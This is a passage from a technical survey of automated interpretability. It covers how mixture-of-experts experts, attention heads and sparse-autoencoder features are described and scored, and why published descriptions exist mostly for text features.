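Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, seem to conclude the opposite, that the same few experts receive much of the router's weight in every subject. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains and recorded the router's weights on each question. Within a layer, the most heavily weighted experts were largely the same across domains, with an average overlap of about 0.87 (1 means identical sets).

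A layer's "standing committee" consists of experts that are among the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains and that combine a high average rank with little variation between domains. These are examples from the beginning, middle and end of each model:

| Model | Experts per layer | Committee size | Share of routing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 4, 3, 4 | 66%, 61%, 71% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 3, 2, 3 | 44%, 30%, 44% |
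| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 4, 5, 3 | 54%, 67%, 51% |

The main difficulty is that, by default, the team measured only the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way, whatever the subject. If these did, the router was processing almost the same token each time, and an expert that specialises in the ends of prompts would look like an expert for everything. The paper does include supplementary results on ordinary web text, and a case study in which words like "the", "in" and "which" also go to committee members across domains. But one would expect every subject to share these common function words.

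Committee membership also depends on how many experts the router picks. Reducing this number from 8 to 6 in OLMoE left only 39% of the original committee members in place.

To test whether the committees matter, Wang and colleagues blocked one layer's committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and reran the exam. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12% in the layers they highlight, and the share of unanswered questions rose from 3% to more than a third. They acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with blocking other experts of similar weight. With the committee in layer 26 blocked, only about 5% of the answers the model gave were correct, while guessing among four options would get 25%. Loss of knowledge alone wouldn't explain a score below chance, so blocking these experts may have broken the format of the answers.

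### Do the two findings conflict?

The two studies mostly concern different things. Herbst and colleagues describe one expert at a time, based on the moments when it adds most to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues study groups of experts, or committees, using the average weight the router assigns. A committee with 67% of the weight may contribute much less than 67% of the layer's output if its members' output vectors are short.

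The two papers also agree that experts don't divide work by subject. An expert that continues phrases after "and" would be useful in both law and chemistry, so a model full of narrow task experts should use many of the same experts across subjects. The papers disagree about the experts outside the committee. Wang and colleagues suggest that these handle specialist knowledge, whereas Herbst and colleagues find that experts throughout the model perform narrow tasks.

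The two papers may even describe the same expert. Wang and colleagues list expert 17 as a committee member in OLMoE's sixteenth and last layer. Herbst and colleagues give expert 17 in layer 15 as an example of an expert that closes LaTeX environments. If Herbst and colleagues count layers from zero, as their notation suggests, and both teams number experts the same way, these are the same expert. It would then be a LaTeX specialist when it is most active, and also one of three experts that together receive 44% of the routing weight at the end of exam questions on every subject.

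Both descriptions could be accurate but incomplete. Closing a bracket and reaching the end of a question may have something in common, or the expert may do unrelated things. Either way, "closes LaTeX environments" would poorly describe what the expert usually does. Someone could check this by giving an explainer excerpts from the expert's whole range of activation and scoring the label on a random sample of the tokens routed to the expert.

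### Dictionaries and labels for MoE models

*Qwen-Scope* is the largest of these releases, with 14 groups of SAEs for seven models. Two of these models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, are MoE. Each has two dictionaries for every layer, one with 32,768 features and one with 131,072. Together, the dictionaries for both models have about 14.4 million features. They all take the residual stream as input.

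*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds dictionaries for attention outputs and MLP outputs, but only for dense Qwen3 models. Even an MLP-output dictionary for an MoE layer would normally take the weighted sum $y$ as input, which already mixes the experts' outputs.

The release contains only weights, so feature descriptions have to come from elsewhere. In June 2026, Lin and Chanin listed labelled Qwen-Scope dictionaries for one layer in each of three dense models (Qwen3.5-2B, 9B and 27B). Neither MoE model was on that list or among the models on Neuronpedia's front page in mid-October.

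The exception is gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which runs 4 of the 32 experts in each layer. In November 2025, Neuronpedia added dictionaries for it by the researcher Andy Arditi, with automatic labels and exemplars from chats and other text.

Neuronpedia's front page does not list Goodfire's dictionaries for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger MoE model. The Llama Scope R1 release there is easy to mistake for them, but it covers DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a dense Llama model.

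Coverage of neurons may be changing. The index of Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists a November 2026 post announcing 8.6 million neurons for nine models, but it does not name the models. If Qwen3-30B-A3B is one of them, it alone would account for more than half of that number.

The closest thing to a description dataset for whole experts is an appendix to *The Expert Strikes Back* that lists every label the team produced, including labels for 384 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The code is also public, so others could extend the list.

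## Attention heads

An attention head is harder to describe than an expert. Both output a vector, but an expert works on one token at a time, while a head copies information from one token to another. The describe-and-score loop requires one number per token, and it isn't obvious which number to use for a head.

### A pattern over pairs of tokens

At token $t$, a head compares the residual-stream vector $x_t$ with the vector at each token $s$ up to and including $t$. It then copies information from those tokens in proportion to how well they match:

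$$a_{t,s} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad y_t = W_{OV} \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, x_s$$

The weights $a_{t,s}$ form the attention pattern and add up to 1 for each $t$. The matrix $W_{QK}$ (for "query" and "key") determines which positions the head attends to, and $W_{OV}$ (for "output" and "value") determines what it copies from them. The head adds the vector $y_t$ to the stream.

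Induction heads, which continue repeated text, depend on both matrices. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This takes two steps:

1. At the first "Sally", some heads look back one token and record that the last token was "Aunt".
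2. At the second "Aunt", the induction heads look back to "Sally" and copy it, which makes "Sally" the likely next word.

In this prompt, the induction heads attended to "Sally" partly by matching names in general and partly by matching the names of aunts and uncles.

Suppose an explainer had to describe one of these induction heads from marked text. Brackets around the second "Aunt" would show only where the head writes, and brackets around "Sally" would show only where it attends. Neither would show that the first "Aunt" matters. In an excerpt of 128 tokens, a neuron has 128 activations, while a head has 8,256 attention weights, one for each pair.

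One way to reduce these to one number per token is to take the largest attention weight at each token. This can mislead because the weights always add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still puts its weight somewhere, often on the first token. Another option is the length of $y_t$, which Herbst and colleagues used in a similar way for experts. That measures how much the head writes, but outputs of equal length get the same number even if they point in unrelated directions.

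### Reading what a head copies from its weights

One way to avoid choosing exemplars is to describe the head without running the model. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, call their method MAPS. It turns $W_{OV}$ into a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$M_{s,t} = u_t^\top\, W_{OV}\, e_s$$

Here $e_s$ is the model's input vector for token $s$, and $u_t$ is the vector it uses to score $t$ as the next token. A large entry means that when the head attends to $s$, it raises the score of $t$. If the row for "France" is highest at "Paris", and the rows for other countries are highest at their own capitals, the head probably maps countries to capitals.

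The table is far too large to read in full, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries. MAPS therefore narrows it down in three steps:

1. For each token, divide the length of $W_{OV}e_s$ by the length of $e_s$. Keep the 30 tokens with the highest ratios, because these are the ones the head affects most.
2. List the five tokens that the head promotes most for each of them.
3. Give the lists to GPT-4o and ask it to describe any clear pattern, or to answer that there is none.

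Elhelo and Geva used GPT-4o to look for patterns in all 2,224 heads of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, and it described one in 62% of them. The rate was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers, but 20% to 60% in the early and last ones. One head maps units of time to longer ones, such as "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". Others capitalise words or complete fragments, such as "inhib" to "inhibition". Early heads may be harder to describe because they work with information that doesn't correspond to particular output words.

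In a human study, GPT-4o was right 80% of the time about whether a pattern was present. This figure doesn't measure how many descriptions were correct, because a description could identify a real pattern and still define it too broadly.

The stronger evidence concerns 20 relations that the team chose in advance, such as country to capital. For each relation, they scored a head by the share of known pairs for which it promoted the right answer. For 13 of the relations, they then removed the highest-scoring heads and tested the model. These are some of the accuracies for Pythia 12B:

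| Relation | All heads | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads | Other tasks, before and after removing the relation's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83%, 79% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% | 91%, 74% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, 63% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95%, 88% |

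The weights clearly contain useful information about what the heads do. But the team removed as many as 150 heads at once, so the results support the labels for groups of heads better than the label for any one head. The removals also don't test GPT-4o's descriptions, which were evaluated only in the human study.

MAPS leaves out $W_{QK}$. For an induction head, the table would show that each token mostly promotes itself, and GPT-4o might write "copies tokens". That description is correct, but it would equally fit a head that copies the subject of the sentence. MAPS can also only describe operations that map single tokens to single tokens, which excludes idioms and anything to do with position.

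Elhelo and Geva released their code and mappings, so others can apply the method to more models. The method needs no text corpus, and reading the weights takes little compute compared with running the model over millions of excerpts.

### Writing a program for where it looks

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, describe the part of a head that MAPS leaves out. Their explainer, Claude Sonnet 4, writes a short Python program that takes in a text and predicts the head's whole attention pattern. For each head:

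1. Run children's stories from the TinyStories dataset through the subject model and record the attention patterns.
2. Give the explainer the strongest 2.5% of the weights, each with its pair of tokens, and ask for a program.
3. Run the program on other stories and compare its pattern $\hat{A}$ with the real one.
4. Show the explainer the best and worst predictions, ask for a revision, and keep whichever version does better.

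The score is a version of intersection over union for continuous weights:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{t,s} \min(A_{t,s}, \hat{A}_{t,s})}{\sum_{t,s} \max(A_{t,s}, \hat{A}_{t,s})}$$

A program suits this task well because it can express a rule about pairs exactly, and anyone can run it on new text without needing a language model to simulate it. The library of 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150 in API fees, or nine cents per head.

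The average IoU was 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama-1.1B and 0.79 for Llama-3B. It was lower for BERT, whose heads can also attend to later tokens. These figures use the best program in the library for each head, which was almost never the one the explainer had written for that head. In TinyLlama, the best program was a different one for 99.9% of heads, and using it raised the average by 0.39, so the explainer's own programs must have averaged about 0.35. Trying every program on every head seems to have mattered more than studying each head individually.

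Even a program with one of the higher scores can miss the interesting part of a head's behaviour. If a head puts 0.8 of its weight on the first token and 0.2 on the subject of the sentence, a program that always chooses the first token would get an IoU of $0.8/1.2 \approx 0.67$, close to the GPT-2 average, while ignoring the subject. The best-matching programs for many GPT-2 heads mostly attend to the first token. Hayes and colleagues compared their programs with random and uniform attention, but not with a rule that always picks the first token.

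Hayes and colleagues also replaced the models' real attention patterns with the programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads, starting with the best matches, raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by as little as 16% on average. Replacing 5% to 10% of the heads with programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000%, so the choice of program matters. In TinyLlama, however, deleting the first quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them. The researchers suggest that these heads mostly attend to the first token and contribute little, which fits the worry about the scores.

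### When does a head activate a given neuron?

Another approach is to study the head's effect on something that does have a single activation. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, use "next-token neurons", MLP neurons in late layers whose output strongly promotes one particular word. Feldhus and Kopf use this method in their survey to illustrate how researchers can generate descriptions of heads. For a neuron that promotes "as", it works like this:

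1. Run 10,000 passages through the model and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most. Shorten each one from the front while the neuron keeps at least 80% of its activation.
2. For every earlier head, multiply its output by the neuron's input weights. The result is how much the head pushes the neuron to activate, and a head counts as active if its result is more than two standard deviations above the average.
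3. Take heads that are active on between 25% and 75% of the passages, and ask GPT-4 what separates the active passages from the inactive ones.
4. Give GPT-4 the explanation and ten new passages, and ask it to predict where the head is active.

One head activated the "as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". For the neuron that promotes "number", one head was active in rankings ("debuted at number one") and another in references to phone, account and passport numbers.

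The method reduces a vector to one number by measuring it along a single direction, but the resulting label applies to one head paired with one neuron. The same head could get a different label when paired with a different neuron.

Most of the labels also predicted little. The average score in GPT-2 Large was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Removing a head lowered the probability of the associated word more on passages where the head was active than on those where it wasn't, so there is a connection between the two. The effect was small, possibly because other heads do the same job or compensate for the missing one.

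GPT-4's explanations were worst for heads that resembled induction heads. Each passage that activated these heads contained a different repeated phrase, such as "huge amounts of money to go there" or "how many minutes are there". GPT-4's explanation was that the head responds to "a more complex context or multiple ideas". It searched for words that the passages shared, but the pattern was a relation between words within each passage. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and a newer one might detect the repetition, especially if the prompt marked both copies.

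### Replacing heads with features

Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs, such as those in Gemma Scope 2, avoid the problem by decomposing the attention layer as a whole. Each feature has one activation per token, so the normal loop works. Researchers have used these features to distinguish induction heads that detect long repeated phrases from those that detect short ones.

The labels on Neuronpedia show that the choice of prompt still matters. For a feature in layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, GPT-4o-mini used the ordinary method for marking active tokens and wrote "references to online content and resource links", which could describe a feature anywhere in a model. For an attention feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, GPT-4o-mini used the oai_attention-head method and wrote "attends to the 'github' token from the paired 'github' token", which identifies both ends of the connection. Neuronpedia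 has no label for some features, such as feature 35,178 in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small.

An SAE of this kind takes in the layer's output after attention has done its work, so it can't explain why the heads looked where they did. Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), from the research group OpenMOSS, replaces the layer with a large number of much simpler heads and learns new attention patterns for them. Each simple head reads one direction $v_i$ and writes one direction $o_i$, so it has a single activation at every token:

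$$z_i(t) = \sum_{s \le t} a^{(i)}_{t,s}\,(v_i \cdot x_s)$$

Suppose a Lorsa feature detects names, and $v_i \cdot x_s$ is 5 at "Sally" and 0 elsewhere. If the feature puts 0.8 of its attention on "Sally" at the second "Aunt", its activation there is 0.8 × 5 = 4. An explainer can rank tokens by this number as usual, and the terms in the sum show which earlier tokens contributed to it.

Neuronpedia added Lorsa for Qwen3-1.7B in April 2026. Its dashboards show these contributions when a user points at a token, according to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026). The dictionary for layer 24, *24-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64*, has about 16,000 features, and its name suggests that 64 are active at a time.

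*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that attention-output SAEs and Lorsa both split operations like induction over many features, because each feature can write in only one direction. An induction head can copy "Sally", "Glenea" or any other word by one rule. A dictionary might represent this as separate features for copying names, copying species and so on. Each feature would have an accurate label, but none of the labels would state the general rule.

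Features can also help explain the attention pattern of a real head. Since the stream is approximately a sum of feature directions $d_i$ with activations $f_i$, the attention score (before softmax and scaling) splits into contributions from pairs of features:

$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s \approx \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_t)\, f_j(x_s)\; d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j$$

By splitting attention scores into terms for pairs of features, Kamath and colleagues found that the induction heads in the "Aunt Sally" prompt were matching on a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed that feature from what the heads could match at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead. If the features already have labels, the largest terms give a readable explanation of why a head attends from one token to another in a particular text. Describing the head in general requires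 the further step of combining many such explanations. The split also doesn't account for competition between tokens, although a head may attend to a token only because no earlier token matched better.

### One description for each singular vector

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, take the directions from the head's own weights, so they don't have to train a dictionary. A singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts, ordered by strength:

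$$W_{QK} = \sum_i \lambda_i\, q_i k_i^\top, \qquad W_{OV} = \sum_i \omega_i\, o_i v_i^\top$$

Each $q_i$ is paired with a $k_i$. The head's score for a pair of tokens rises when the attending token has a large component along $q_i$ and the earlier token has one along $k_i$. The $v_i$ directions determine how strongly the head copies information from the tokens it attends to. Each direction gives one number per token, so Cho and colleagues could run a pipeline like EleutherAI's on these directions as if they were SAE features.

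They did this for the three strongest directions of each type in all 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B. These labels are for head 25 in layer 11, lightly shortened:

| Direction | What it determines | Label | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_2$ | Which tokens look | Cultural or religious festivals, especially Christmas | 0.96 |
| $k_2$ | Which tokens they look for | Months, holidays and seasonal events | 1.00 |
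| $-v_1$ | What the head copies | Christmas and related holidays | 0.93 |
| $-v_2$ | What the head copies | Pumpkin spice and Halloween | 0.96 |
| $q_1$ | Which tokens look | "From" followed by a place | 0.85 |
| $k_1$ | Which tokens they look for | "Inc", file extensions and abbreviations like NY | 0.67 |

The minus signs are included because a singular vector has no preferred sign, so each direction may need two labels. With three directions of each of three types, a head may need up to 18 labels.

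When "pumpkin" comes after "Halloween" in a text, this head attends from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween" and seems to add the sense of a Halloween pumpkin. Setting $\lambda_2$ to zero weakened that connection, as expected from the labels for $q_2$ and $k_2$. This is better evidence than the F1 scores. Cho and colleagues warn against relying on those scores because earlier work found that the same kind of pipeline can produce plausible explanations for random directions.

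Many other directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that these may represent something too abstract for an explainer that looks for shared words. Or they may not represent any one thing, since the decomposition picks strong directions at right angles to one another, whether or not they are meaningful. Llama models also rotate the query and key vectors according to their positions. A fixed $W_{QK}$ leaves out this rotation, so the labels can't cover a head's preference for nearby or distant tokens.

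The team plans to publish the code once a journal or conference accepts the paper.

### Matching heads to phrases

CLIP's shared space for images and text also makes it possible to label attention heads without an explainer that looks at pictures. The vector for an image is largely a sum of what the encoder's parts add to it, so Gandelsman and colleagues could match the outputs of CLIP's attention heads to phrases. If a head's contribution varies over images in the same direction as the vectors for "red", "green" and "blue", then "colours" is a natural label. As with CLIP-Dissect, the result depends on the list of phrases.

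*Head Pursuit* (2025) extends the idea to language models and to models that take images and produce text. It starts from a property, such as colours, numbers or sentiment, and a fixed dictionary of directions with known meanings. It then finds the heads that align best with the property using matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the direction that explains most of what remains. Reversing the sign of those heads' outputs damaged performance on related tasks, and strengthening the outputs made the model produce more words related to the property. Like MAPS with its predefined relations, the method finds heads for concepts specified in advance, so a head with any other function would stay unlabelled.

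### HeadVis: 36,000 heads to look through

In May 2026, Anthropic published HeadVis, a tool that helps people work out for themselves what a head does. A user picks a head from a scatter plot of simple measurements, then looks at texts in which the head's attention weights are high. Pointing at a token shows which tokens the head attends to from there. If the model has a dictionary, the tool can also split a connection into pairs of features.

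One of these measurements, the induction score, is the average weight that a head gives to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, as from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". Heads with high scores are easy to find and mostly easy to understand. Luger and colleagues also found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that does something similar with rhymes. At the word "gleam" in a poem, it attends to the line break after "dream". The feature pairs show that the head matches a line ending with an "ea" sound to a line break after an "ee" sound, then copies the line break. The induction score misses most of this because it counts only exact repetitions.

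Neuronpedia added HeadVis in June 2026. Lin and Chanin report that it covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, and anyone can download the measurements and example texts. This makes attention heads one of the most widely covered kinds of unit on the site, at least for browsing.

None of this appears to include written descriptions. The announcement mentions automatic explanations only for the SAEs released at the same time. The documentation for the code, Anthropic's *headvis*, lists measurements, example texts, attention weights and plots for each head, but no field for a label. The release gives users far more than raw activations, but it does not reach the third of the five levels of coverage, at which units have descriptions.

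Hybrid models also complicate the head count slightly. Lin and Chanin count 192 heads in Qwen3.5-0.8B, or eight in each of 24 layers. But Qwen describes the model as six repetitions of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer, so only six layers have ordinary attention. The head selector on Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-0.8B* page lists only those six layers (3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23), with eight heads in each, for a total of 48. The other 18 layers are recurrent, and their heads don't compute the kind of attention pattern that HeadVis displays. It's unclear which count the total of 36,000 heads uses for models like this one, though here the difference is only 144 heads.

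### How many labels does a head need?

Even a perfect explainer would have trouble writing one sentence about some heads. Luger and colleagues looked closely at a head in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. It turned out to do at least three things:

| Behaviour | Example | Where the head looks |
|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | The end of a line | From one line break to the previous one |
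| Years | 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776" | From "776" to "1" |
| Long words | "interpretability", split into "interpret" and "ability" | From "ability" to "interpret" |

The three behaviours also form separate clusters in the head's internal vectors, so they probably aren't one behaviour that looks different in the text. A label based on the original study, such as "tracks line breaks", would miss the other two. The label "joins the parts of a split year" is too broad, because the model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way but the head attends strongly only up to 1986. Nothing in the example texts suggested this limit, which Luger and colleagues found by testing each year.

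Attention heads with more than one function seem to be common, at least on a looser definition. Among the heads to which MAPS assigned any of its 20 relations, 38% in GPT-2 XL and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B had relations from more than one category, such as translation and general knowledge. Context can also change what a head does. In Llama-3.1 8B, the MAPS scores for mapping a word to its last letter had a correlation of 0.67 with the heads' actual outputs when each head could attend only to the word itself, but 0.36 when it could also attend to the rest of the prompt.

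An attention head can write in many directions, so it can do several jobs and keep the results separate without help from other heads. A neuron can also respond to unrelated things, but it always writes in the same direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. This difference is a good reason to label each behaviour of a head as well as the head as a whole.

Splitting a head's behavior too finely is also a mistake. Luger and colleagues studied another head that helps Claude answer multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, it does many things that look different, such as linking a speaker to a line of dialogue, and each involves different features. Yet its weights map these features to nearly the same place. Their best guess is that the head has one general function, finding the content that the model is about to repeat, but they aren't sure. They note that they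 or a grading model could check every example against a written description.

Example texts can also fail to show what a head is responding to. A third head tends to attend from places to things that don't belong with them. In 185 sentences listing four cities from one country and one from elsewhere, the country's name attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. But in a real text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia onto that "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. An explainer given only the marked words "Ivory" and "a" could not have produced this explanation.

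Someone could still use Neuronpedia's exports as a starting point for describing its heads. The HeadVis format groups example texts into ten bands by how active the head is, so the explainer would get examples of ordinary behaviour as well as the extremes. The explainer could list several behaviours for each head, as MAIA does with "OR". To score the list, another model could use it to predict where the head attends from a marked token in a new text. Leaving out the first token would prevent heads that mostly attend to it from getting high scores through trivial predictions.

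## Why released descriptions are mostly of text features

Methods now exist for describing units in vision models, MoE layers and attention heads, but few of these units have published descriptions. There are five likely explanations:

1. Each text feature has one activation per token, which makes it easy to display and rank.
2. Descriptions of text are cheap to write and score.
3. Explainers' prompts suit ordinary prose better than other material.
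4. Shared software and hosting favour text models.
5. Researchers and funders mostly ask about language models.

People could fill many of the gaps with existing tools if the obstacle is money or habit, but they will need new methods if the obstacle is the units themselves.

### One activation per token

An image feature has an activation value at every patch, just as a text feature has one at every token, so a researcher can colour the patches of a photograph as they would colour words, and rank photographs by their highest value to find exemplars. Network Dissection named vision units from activation maps as early as 2017. The shape of the activations therefore can't explain why vision models lack labels.

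It is a better explanation for attention heads, which have a weight for every pair of tokens, and for recurrent states, which can hold information from much earlier in a text.

A subtler advantage of text over images is that exactly the same token keeps recurring. EleutherAI used this to find features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. It looked for features with 20 or fewer different tokens among the top 80% of their activations, then placed each of those tokens among 19 random ones. If the feature was still active, context made no difference, and a list of the tokens would describe the feature well. Many features in the early layers of GPT-2 were like this. Two patches from different photographs are almost never identical, so there is no equivalent shortcut for images.

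A language model's outputs can also help explain its features. EleutherAI had Llama-3 70B describe a feature that was active on function words and punctuation. Llama identified no pattern in those tokens, but it inferred from the words the feature made more likely, such as "her", "she" and "herself", that the feature promotes feminine pronouns. Vision encoders don't predict a next word, and Joseph and colleagues note that interpreting an encoder's outputs usually takes other methods, such as comparing vectors or generating an image.

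This difference probably matters little in practice, because extra information of this kind didn't significantly improve EleutherAI's scores on average and sometimes made the descriptions vaguer. The difference also doesn't apply to the language model inside a vision-language model, where a feature that responds to image patches can still promote words.

### What a description costs

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that the API calls to describe 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 (about 0.09 cents per feature) or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (about 0.6 cents), compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods (about 13 cents). Most of the saving comes from scoring descriptions by detection instead of simulation, which reduces the input needed to test a description on five excerpts from about 24,000 tokens to fewer than 800.

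The low totals include very little scoring. Judging by EleutherAI's token counts, $8,500 covers one description per feature and one test of it on five excerpts. EleutherAI used 70 excerpts per feature in its detection experiments. Scoring that many would take 14 such tests and raise the total to about $58,000. The added cost may be one reason so many published descriptions have no scores.

The same token counts allow a rough estimate for images, under these assumptions:

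- The explainer gets 20 images and the scorer gets five.
- Each image takes 576 tokens, as in the LLaVA design.
- The instructions are as long as EleutherAI's.
- Input costs $3 per million tokens and output costs $15, which comes close to EleutherAI's figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens for the description | 963 | 11,917 |
| Input tokens for the test | 778 | 3,658 |
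| Cost per feature | 0.6 cents | 4.7 cents |
| Cost for 1.5 million features | $8,800 | $71,000 |

Images would cost about eight times as much as text. Prices have changed since 2024, but the ratio would be similar for any model with the same price for text and image tokens. The ratio depends much more on the number of tokens per image, and would be less than three with 150 tokens per image.

Cost is a reason to expect fewer descriptions of vision features, but not a complete absence of them. Even $71,000 is only about a third of the estimated cost of describing text features with the earlier methods. Cost is a bigger obstacle for agents like MAIA, which cost about 65 cents per ResNet-50 neuron.

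Several much cheaper datasets are also missing. The table below uses the Llama 3.1 price for text features and the image estimate for CLIP. For attention heads, it uses the nine cents per head that Hayes and colleagues paid for their programs.

| Units without published descriptions | Number | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| One of Qwen-Scope's smaller dictionaries for Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32,768 features | $28 |
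| Residual-stream dictionaries for all 24 layers of Mamba-130m | 589,824 features | $510 |
| One Prisma dictionary for CLIP | 49,152 features | $2,300 |
| The heads in Neuronpedia's HeadVis release | About 36,000 heads | $3,200 |

These figures exclude the cost of running the subject model to collect exemplars. That cost should be minor for Mamba-130m, but it can be a serious obstacle for the largest MoE models. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes the engineering behind its work on Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. By contrast, Anthropic developed its early dictionaries in 2023 on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons.

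### A model that reads only Python

If explainers work best on prose, they should also have trouble with some text models. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer is a good test because it was trained only on Python code. When Lin and colleagues prepared it for Neuronpedia in April 2026, the site's existing explainers gave its units labels like "snippets of code".

That label is accurate but useless, since everything this model processes is code. It could still get a decent score, because in a test with 50 active excerpts and 20 inactive ones, a scorer using it would accept all 70 and be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI avoids this problem by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive excerpts. By that measure, the label would get 50%, the same as guessing.

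Lin and colleagues wrote a new explainer for Python, which produced more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable". Existing Python datasets contained comments, variable names and strings with words that the model had never learned, which made the exemplars uninterpretable, so the team removed or replaced those words. They labelled positive and negative activations separately. One neuron's highest activations were on the keyword `for`, and its most negative were on the function `sorted`.

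Their post gives examples but no scores, so it isn't clear how much each change helped. Still, the original explainers failed on a text model, and one team fixed the problem in a single release. Unsuitable prompts can explain a poor first attempt at a new kind of model, but they are a weak explanation for a gap that lasts for years.

Photographs shouldn't be much harder than text, since current vision-language models can already describe them. But no change of wording will make Evo 2's DNA exemplars readable to an explainer.

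### Software and hosting

Joseph and colleagues attribute the slower progress in vision partly to a lack of tools, trained weights and standard code. In 2025 they released Prisma, which provides all three, and they knew of no other open toolkit made specifically for interpretability work on vision models. No description dataset for Prisma's dictionaries seems to have appeared since, which suggests that the lack of these resources was not the main obstacle.

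Meanwhile, the software for language models has kept improving. Neuronpedia's interp-engine, released in August 2026, uses the same names for access points in every architecture it supports, so researchers don't need special code for each model. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers library. In a side-by-side demonstration on the same model, interp-engine finished about seven times faster.

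Lin says the supported models range "from GPT2 to Gemma 4". The announcement covers only language models, although some also accept images. The release would therefore be of little use for studying a vision model like DINO. It could help a lot with mixture-of-experts models, since it covers DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The engine normally runs on vLLM, which can also run many models that combine attention and recurrent layers, according to PyTorch.

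Other libraries have expanded in the same direction. TransformerLens, a widely used library for reading and changing activations, used to require a new implementation of each architecture. Version 3 instead connects to the existing Hugging Face model through an adapter. According to its developers, it now supports 48 architectures, up from about two dozen model families in version 2. The `transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures` package includes adapters for Mamba, LLaVA, the multimodal version of Gemma 3 and several MoE models.

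Some of this support is partial. The adapter for Qwen3's MoE models can't handle versions that also have ordinary MLP layers. Recurrent models can also take much more work to add. In candle-mi, another interpretability library, adding an unusual transformer takes an estimated 30 or so lines of code, but adding Mamba or RWKV takes more than 500, according to its documentation. InterpKit, still in beta, is meant to remove this work with a single interface for transformers, state-space models and vision models. According to Neuronpedia, circuit-tracer, a tool for tracing how features affect one another, has worked since January 2026 with any model in the Transformers library once the user supplies a simple mapping.

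Missing tool support doesn't always prevent a release. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* reports that neither TransformerLens nor SAELens could yet handle the model's hybrid design, but it still provides a dictionary and a catalogue of its features. TransformerLens has since added an adapter for Qwen3.5.

Hosting may now matter more than the software that reads activations. All 14 dictionaries in Neuronpedia's June 2026 table came with automatic labels. Someone who publishes a dictionary for CLIP on Hugging Face has to arrange their own labelling and a site for browsing the results.

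### What do researchers ask for?

There is little direct evidence about demand. In June 2026, Lin and Chanin asked Neuronpedia's users which models they cared about most and which the site should add. No Neuronpedia blog post from then until mid-October has a title announcing the results. Neuronpedia's *fall update* of November 2025 introduced Llama 3.3 70B "by popular demand". That model processes only text, but one example can't show how many people wanted something else.

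Even a published poll result would be hard to interpret, because Neuronpedia specialises in language models and a poll there would mostly miss people who study vision encoders, who have little reason to visit the site. It would be better to survey interpretability researchers more broadly, or to compare requests for text and vision models on a site that hosts both.

Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect all described vision units before OpenAI published its GPT-2 XL descriptions in 2023, which suggests that researchers' interests can change. They probably turned to language models as these became more capable and more widely used. There is also some demand outside language, since Goodfire and the Arc Institute worked on a DNA model.

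### Which gaps does each reason explain?

| Reason | Type | Gaps it would predict | Gaps it leaves unexplained |
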